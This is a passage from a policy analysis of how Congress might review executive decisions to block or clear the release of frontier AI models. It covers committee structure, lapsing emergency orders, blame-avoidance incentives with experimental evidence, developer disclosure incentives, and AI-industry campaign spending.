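Some members doubt that Congress, as now organised, can handle AI. "I don't have faith in this institution," Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, told a House roundtable in April, according to the Associated Press article *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Several senators want a select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject. Others prefer a joint committee, with members from both chambers.

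On September 9, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked for a Senate select committee on AI, and Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico did the same on September 24. Luján argued that AI was advancing faster than existing committees and their technical staff could consistently evaluate. Temporary task forces had taught members about it, but he wanted an institution that could build expertise and sustain oversight (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He did not say in his letter who would sit on the committee or exactly what it would control.

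The proposal became part of the Senate Democrats' leadership contest after the midterms. John Hickenlooper of Colorado withheld his endorsement and urged both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to create a select committee. Van Hollen backed a joint select committee. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately support it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

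Schumer won on December 1 without stating his position. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries had declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. The Center for American Progress supports a joint select committee, mainly because it sees danger in AI systems automating AI research (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*). On December 4, AP reported that lawmakers still had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee.

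Republicans have had the same quarrel. Jay Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for a House select committee and that existing committees feared he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away". Their resistance is partly self-interested but also practical, since they already have staff and unfinished AI bills, and a new panel would have to start again in January.

Luján says his committee would "complement, not displace" the other committees. That might win over some chairs, but it would leave the committee with little control over a vote on a model. A resolution cancelling an export-control order would probably still go to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. If Congress wanted the new committee's experts to handle such a resolution, it would have to assign it to them in the review statute.

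In 1946 Congress gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considerable power. The committee could write legislation, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Its members came to know the subject well, but critics thought it grew too close to the nuclear industry. Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee would risk growing too close to AI developers, because it would depend on a few of them for much of its information.

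For now, House members have formed a cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues write that the caucus plans to assess AI incidents quickly through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is easy to set up, but it cannot subpoena witnesses and has no special right to classified files, so it could do little if the Commerce Department or a developer refused to talk.

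### Emergency orders that lapse

Supporters of legislative review have a good answer to the problem of speed: an emergency order that takes effect at once and lapses unless Congress renews it. The government could then respond to a danger within hours but couldn't keep a model off the market for long without Congress's consent.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations before Parliament votes on them. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is on a break that would last more than five days after the government makes the regulations, it has to return within those five days.

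The method would have done little in the two cases from 2026. With a 30-day limit, Congress would never have had to vote on Fable 5, because Commerce lifted its order first. Anthropic and its customers would at least have known from the first day that the ban could not last beyond July 12 without a vote. With a seven-day limit, the order would have lapsed on June 19 unless Congress renewed it. House members were still asking Commerce for its evidence on June 18, so they would have had to vote with little evidence or let the order lapse.

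Congress can vote quickly on a case it may not understand. Over a weekend in March 2005, it passed a law about a single patient, Terri Schiavo. Doctors had removed her feeding tube under a Florida court's order, and the law let federal judges hear her parents' case. Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader and a heart surgeon, had questioned her diagnosis after watching videos of her. An autopsy later supported her doctors' diagnosis.

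The government requested a delay for GPT-5.6 but didn't order one, so there was no order that could lapse. Even if Congress treated such requests as orders, a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government could describe the delay as its own choice.

A recess could also end a justified block by accident. A 30-day order issued on September 18 would have lapsed in October while the House was away, even if most members thought the model was dangerous. The British duty to return would solve this, as long as Congress could not waive it as easily as the House suspended its deadline for voting on tariffs.

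The lapse rule would be most useful against a block that lasted for months. Congress would have time to hear the developer and study the test results, and officials would have to win a vote to keep the block in place. The law would also need to bar officials from reissuing an expired order on the same facts, as the FRONTIER Act does.

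## How moving the decision to legislators changes incentives

Officials and developers would plan around a review power, so it could affect even models that never came to a vote. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. A commerce secretary who knew that Congress would review each clearance might become more careful. He might instead clear more models, because if one did harm he could point out that Congress had let it through.

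### Unequal blame for two mistakes

An official who mistakenly clears a dangerous model is likely to suffer more for it than one who mistakenly blocks a safe model. If a cleared model helps someone shut down a hospital, there are victims, and reporters can find out who signed the clearance. But probably nobody will ever learn that a blocked model would have found the flaw used in such an attack.

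The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied this imbalance at the FDA. He argues that the agency's power rests largely on its reputation for protecting the public. It owes much of that reputation to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who refused in the early 1960s to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. President Kennedy gave her a medal for this, but it is hard to think of a reviewer who became famous for approving a good drug quickly.

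Henry Miller, a former FDA official, disliked Carpenter's 2010 book on the agency but describes the same tendency. In "Drug Kingpin," his review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he writes that a regulator who is vaguely uneasy about a new product will instinctively delay or forbid it.

An agency can still come under pressure for delaying a decision. Carpenter found in earlier work that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease got more press coverage and its patients had richer organisations behind them. Businesses that already depend on an AI model could put similar pressure on Commerce, but a model that has only been used inside the company has no outside users to do this.

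Congress has also deliberately discouraged delay by giving the FDA deadlines of six months for the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market and severe new warnings. The study is observational, and FDA officials had disputed an earlier version of the finding. But deadlines could plausibly have this effect, because people can see immediately that an agency has missed one, whereas the damage from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear.

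The 30-day limit in the American AI Security Act could rush the NSA in the same way. Because the developer may release the model if the NSA misses its deadline, a nervous official could also let the time run out and never sign anything, an option FDA officials don't have.

### Why legislators hand over unpopular choices

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that elected politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. He described several ways politicians can avoid blame, including keeping a question off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else, and joining the popular side once it's clear which side that is.

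Voters' sensitivity to losses suggests that people who lose a tool they rely on will be angrier than people who never got it, so both officials and legislators should find it easier to stop a launch than to withdraw a model already in use. The saccharin ban ran into this problem because people already used the sweetener.

Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asked why Congress so often creates an agency when it could write a law for the courts to enforce. He surveyed several explanations without choosing between them. One is that members want to escape the political consequences of regulating directly, and giving an agency a general mandate lets them disguise their part in the particular decisions that follow. He also considered less cynical explanations, such as a sincere belief that agencies do the job better and uncertainty about how a regulation will work in practice.

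If legislators delegated these decisions to avoid blame, a review procedure would give the decisions back to them. Officials would welcome sharing the blame, and that could change how they decide.

### A simple calculation

Suppose an official cares only about avoiding blame. He blocks a model when p × H > D, where p is the probability of harm, H is the blame he would get for that harm, and D is the blame he would get for delaying a useful product. He therefore blocks when p is greater than D ÷ H.

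Suppose, for illustration, that an official receives 50 units of blame if a released model causes harm and 1 unit for delaying a release. To minimize expected blame, the official blocks any model with more than a 2% chance of causing harm.

Now suppose Congress reviews every clearance, so the public assigns it 60% of the blame if a cleared model does harm. The official's blame for harm drops from 50 to 20, and his threshold rises to 5%, so he clears more models. If Congress instead reviews every block and takes on 60% of the blame for delay, the official's blame for delay drops from 1 to 0.4. His threshold falls to 0.8%, and he blocks more models.

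| What Congress reviews | Official's blame for harm | Official's blame for delay | He blocks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Clearances | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Blocks | 50 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| Both | 20 | 0.4 | 2% |

Without review, the official would block a model with a 3% chance of causing harm, but he would clear it if Congress reviewed clearances. He would clear a model with a 1% chance if there were no review, but would block it if Congress reviewed blocks.

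The effect therefore depends on which decisions Congress reviews, and it may be the opposite of what the sponsors want. The Center for American Progress proposal would let Congress override only restrictions, to protect people from arbitrary ones. But an official who expected Congress to share the blame for a bad restriction would have less reason to avoid imposing one. A version of OVERWATCH for AI models would have Congress review only clearances. Its supporters want fewer dangerous technologies to be released, but an official could use the review as cover for clearing more of them. If Congress reviewed both kinds of decision and took the same share of the blame for each, the two effects would cancel out.

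Clearing more models can be an improvement. If harm from a model would be 20 times as bad for society as a delay, 5% is the right threshold, and the official who blocks at 2% is too cautious. But for the disasters that most of the bills address, the harm may be thousands of times worse than a delay. An official can lose his job only once, so the blame he faces can't keep rising with the number of deaths. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, he should block any model with more than a 0.1% chance of causing harm, so even his original 2% threshold is far too lax. A review that relieved him of blame for harm would push his threshold even higher.

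### When review adds blame

The calculation assumes that a reviewer takes blame away from the official. A review could instead make more trouble for him, through hearings, requests for documents and the embarrassment of losing a vote.

Suppose each reviewed decision adds 0.5 to the official's blame, whatever happens later, and Congress shares none of the blame. If Congress reviews clearances, clearing a model becomes less attractive and his threshold falls from 2% to 1%, while reviewing blocks raises it from 2% to 3%. Sponsors of these bills presumably expect shifts in these directions, which are the reverse of what happens when Congress shares the blame.

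Some evidence suggests that elected politicians add to the blame officials face. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, the political scientists Poul Nielsen and Donald Moynihan gave elected politicians data on how public services were performing. The politicians became more willing to hold the managers responsible, but only when the results looked poor. After a disaster, members of Congress might likewise blame the official who cleared the model, even if they had reviewed the clearance themselves. If this raised the official's blame for harm from 50 to 80, the official would block any model with more than a 1.25% chance of causing it.

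Whether review makes officials bolder or more timid therefore depends largely on whether people blame the person who made a decision or the person who handed that decision to them. Economists have tested which of the two people blame.

### The Zurich experiment

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game for real money in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and player B and 1 each for the other two. He could also pass the decision to B, who then had to choose between the same two divisions.

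One of the two players who could lose could then give up one point to take away up to seven points from the others. To see whom people blamed, the experimenters asked these players in advance how they would punish in each possible situation.

When A chose the unfair division himself, he lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment. When A let B choose and B was unfair, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Delegating therefore spared A about 69% of his punishment, close to the 60% assumed in the calculation above, though he still bore about a quarter of the points the two of them lost. When the division was fair, hardly anyone was punished, whoever had chosen it.

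The players seem to have anticipated this. Only 17% of the A players delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. Delegating earned A an average of 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being unfair. In a ten-round version, the punishers kept blaming mainly B throughout, and the A players delegated more often as the game went on, in 53% of cases in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five.

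Letting a die decide worked less well. An A player lost 4.64 points for being unfair himself and 2.98 when he let the die decide and the result was unfair. People cannot punish a die, and they apparently held A responsible for gambling with their money.

The participants were anonymous students playing for small sums, with no parties, journalists or elections. B also gained as much as A from being unfair, whereas members of Congress may gain nothing from clearing a model. The experiment is good evidence that people tend to blame whoever makes the final choice, but not of how much of the blame Congress would take for an AI disaster.

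### How much blame Congress would attract

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad result. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based only on the outcome or on the players' intentions. By this measure, legislators' responsibility would probably depend heavily on which procedure Congress uses.

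Suppose the public thinks an official is as likely to clear a model as to block it. Suppose also that, under a disapproval procedure, Congress has a 2% chance of overturning a clearance, which may be too high given how rarely such resolutions survive a veto. Before the official decides, the chance of release is 49%. The official's clearance raises it to 98%, and Congress raises it to 100% by letting the deadline pass. The official is responsible for 49 points of the 51-point increase, or 96%, and Congress for 4%.

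Suppose that, under an approval procedure, Congress has a 50% chance of saying yes. The chance of release starts at 25%, rises to 50% when the official proposes the clearance, and reaches 100% when Congress approves it. The official is now responsible for a third of the increase and Congress for two-thirds.

If blame followed these shares, the official's threshold would rise from 2% to about 2.1% under a disapproval procedure and to 6% under an approval procedure. The official would therefore get substantial protection from blame if Congress voted to approve the decision, but very little if members let the deadline for disapproval pass.

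Other experiments make this less certain. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl 2013) describes a version in which the person who received the decision could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players still blamed this intermediary and punished the delegator less. The effect disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. People seem to react to someone making a choice, even if no available choice could have helped them. If so, members who vote on a disapproval resolution that is bound to fail might attract more blame than the 4% suggests, while members who never vote would attract little.

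Shifting blame can also backfire. In an experiment in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, the person in charge made the decision but could have a spokesperson announce it. When the spokesperson announced an unfair decision and there was room to shift blame, people punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more, apparently because of how spokespersons delivered the news. An official who made the decision but had a friendly committee chair present it as Congress's choice might get the same reaction.

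### What developers would disclose

Developers currently publish a lot of information that makes their own products look dangerous, as Anthropic did in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. If such information could trigger a legislative review, developers would have less incentive to publish it.

Legislative review could discourage developers from testing their models in the first place. Suppose a developer is considering an optional test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. It expects a 10% chance of a worrying result, which would trigger a review costing it $100 million in lost sales. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of running the test. A responsible company might run it anyway, particularly if it feared a later lawsuit, but others would find reasons to skip the test or describe the result vaguely.

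Congress could avoid this by starting a review for reasons the developer can't control, such as the amount of computing used in training or the result of a test that every developer must take. Requiring outside auditors to report dangers, as the FRONTIER Act would, would also help, though the developer would still decide what to disclose voluntarily.

Who reads the evidence may matter too. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2025) formally models a political leader who relies on information from an outside party, such as a company. The usual argument for agencies is that they can find out things politicians can't. Tai shows that an agency can also be useful because its policy preferences differ from the leader's, which may lead the outsider to produce better information.

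An AI developer facing a committee that already wants to approve its system needs only enough evidence to avoid embarrassing the committee, while a sceptical agency can demand stronger tests. In theory, Congress could therefore get worse evidence from the same developer by taking the decision away from an agency. The opposite could happen if the agency were friendlier to developers than Congress was.

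A developer might also have reason to supply evidence against its competitors. The June directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude and so had little obvious interest in shutting it off. A direct competitor would have a much stronger interest. If any reported jailbreak could start a review, companies could look for flaws in a rival's new model and report them to Congress on launch day. Some of those reports would be useful, but legislators would have trouble telling a serious flaw from a trivial one in time.

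### Models that nobody hears about

A developer that withholds a model can choose whether to tell anyone. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software companies learned that attackers might soon have similar tools. The public found out from a newspaper report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

If Congress could pressure or order a company to release a model it had withheld, the company would be safest saying nothing about it. It could describe the model as an unfinished experiment, which would be hard to disprove. The public would lose the warning, and Congress would have nothing to review. Even an unused power could discourage announcements, which is a serious practical objection to compelled release, in addition to the legal ones.

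A review that covers only releases also tempts developers to keep their strongest models inside the company, use them to write software or do research, and sell weaker models that don't need review. After the Hugging Face break-in, nobody can assume that keeping a model internal would keep outsiders safe. Congress could reduce the temptation by covering internal use above a certain level, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would.

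### When developers would release

Developers would also time their releases around the review. A developer that expected the Congress sitting from January 2027 to be stricter would try to launch in December 2026. If a new law covered only models released after it took effect, several companies might launch just before that date, with less testing than they had planned. The rush of FDA approvals before deadlines suggests this danger is real, although in that case the officials were hurrying rather than the companies.

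A company could also divide a large improvement into several updates, each too small to need review. A developer that expected to lose a vote could publish the model's weights first if the law allowed it, since no later vote could recall them. A waiting period would prevent this only if it started before publication and applied to every covered model, not just those an official had chosen to examine.

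### Whom developers would lobby

A developer that wants a decision changed now has to persuade a few people at the Commerce Department and the White House, which is why the Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. A congressional vote would involve many more people, but developers would not need to persuade all of them.

Under a disapproval procedure, a developer that wants to protect a clearance would still spend most of its effort on the president. If the president is on its side, it needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain his veto. Under an approval procedure, the developer needs majorities in both chambers, while a competitor that wants to stop the release needs to win over only one chamber. If the rules don't guarantee a vote, the competitor may need to win over only the person who controls the schedule.

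People connected with AI companies already spend heavily on congressional elections. They mostly use super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated in 2026:

- **Leading the Future** favours light federal regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave it $25 million, and another $100 million was tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).
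- **Public First** favours stricter rules. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given large sums to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not use them on elections, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes.

Both companies say they are independent of the groups. Public First said it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

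Both networks supported members who write AI legislation. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte in his primary and described the candidates it chose as "proven legislative champions". Obernolte later sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Public First backed Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican with a bill on nuclear risks from AI. If Congress began voting on individual models, the members who controlled those votes would be obvious targets for the same political spending.

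The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI law. He lost. A member of Congress might well remember that race when deciding how to vote on a company's model.

But Leading the Future also lost support by attacking Bores. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that the group's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it. The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

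Their win records are also less impressive than they look. At least 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, but many were in safe seats. Public First won 10 of 17. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of these groups' influence in Congress comes from members' fear of them, so visible defeats weaken it.

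Even a winning candidate may not do what the donors want. Leading the Future's network spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he endorsed the kind of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects legislators to fear voters more than the industry's money. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

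That is probably true of a recorded vote on a famous model. Money is likely to matter more when few voters are watching, such as when a committee chair decides whether to schedule a hearing or a leader quietly lets a deadline pass. According to NDTV Profit, access to lawmakers is most useful for blocking or weakening a bill, since a bill has to survive so many stages.

All of this spending was about elections and general rules, because Congress has never voted on whether to release a particular model, so it doesn't show how much a company would spend to win such a vote. But the stakes would be unusually concentrated. A general AI law affects every developer, and some may leave the lobbying to others. A vote on one model could cost its developer billions of dollars in sales, and its main competitor might gain much of that business. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive already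 fund opposing networks, so a vote on one company's model could easily become a fight between the two sets of donors.

### Objecting without deciding

Members of Congress would face much the same unequal blame as the official they were reviewing, with less time to study the evidence. If a member votes to release a model that later helps kill people, an opponent can use that vote in an effective campaign ad. Voting to withhold a useful model would probably do the member very little political harm, unless many constituents already use the model. These incentives would give members their own reasons to prefer some procedures over others.

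A disapproval procedure lets legislators avoid most of the risk. If a model looks unpopular, they can vote against it, knowing that the president will probably veto the resolution and the model will be released anyway. They can say they tried to stop it if it does harm, and few people will remember the vote if it turns out well. Members who would rather not take a side can let the deadline pass and blame Commerce later. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Policy* describes legislators blaming agencies for burdensome regulations in the same way.

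An approval procedure makes it harder for legislators to avoid a decision only if the rules guarantee a vote. Otherwise, members may never vote, especially when the parties are attacking each other. Weaver (2013) argues in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* that politics dominated by negative messages tends to end in stalemate. In a stalemate, the model is released or withheld according to the default in the statute, so the members who write that default may have more influence than those who later serve on the committee.

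Investigations are safer for members than votes. A member can issue a subpoena, which can produce useful evidence, without having to say whether a particular model should be available. The new majority seems keen on investigations. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that after the midterms Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that technology executives would have to plant forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas.

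The Senate version of the OVERWATCH Act kept the notice to Congress but dropped the vote. This fits members' preference for avoiding such votes, though senators may have had other reasons. Schoenbrod wanted members to take responsibility for regulation. Anyone who wants the same for decisions about AI models should expect many members to resist a guaranteed vote, because they would be voting to give themselves a duty that they have good political reasons not to want.
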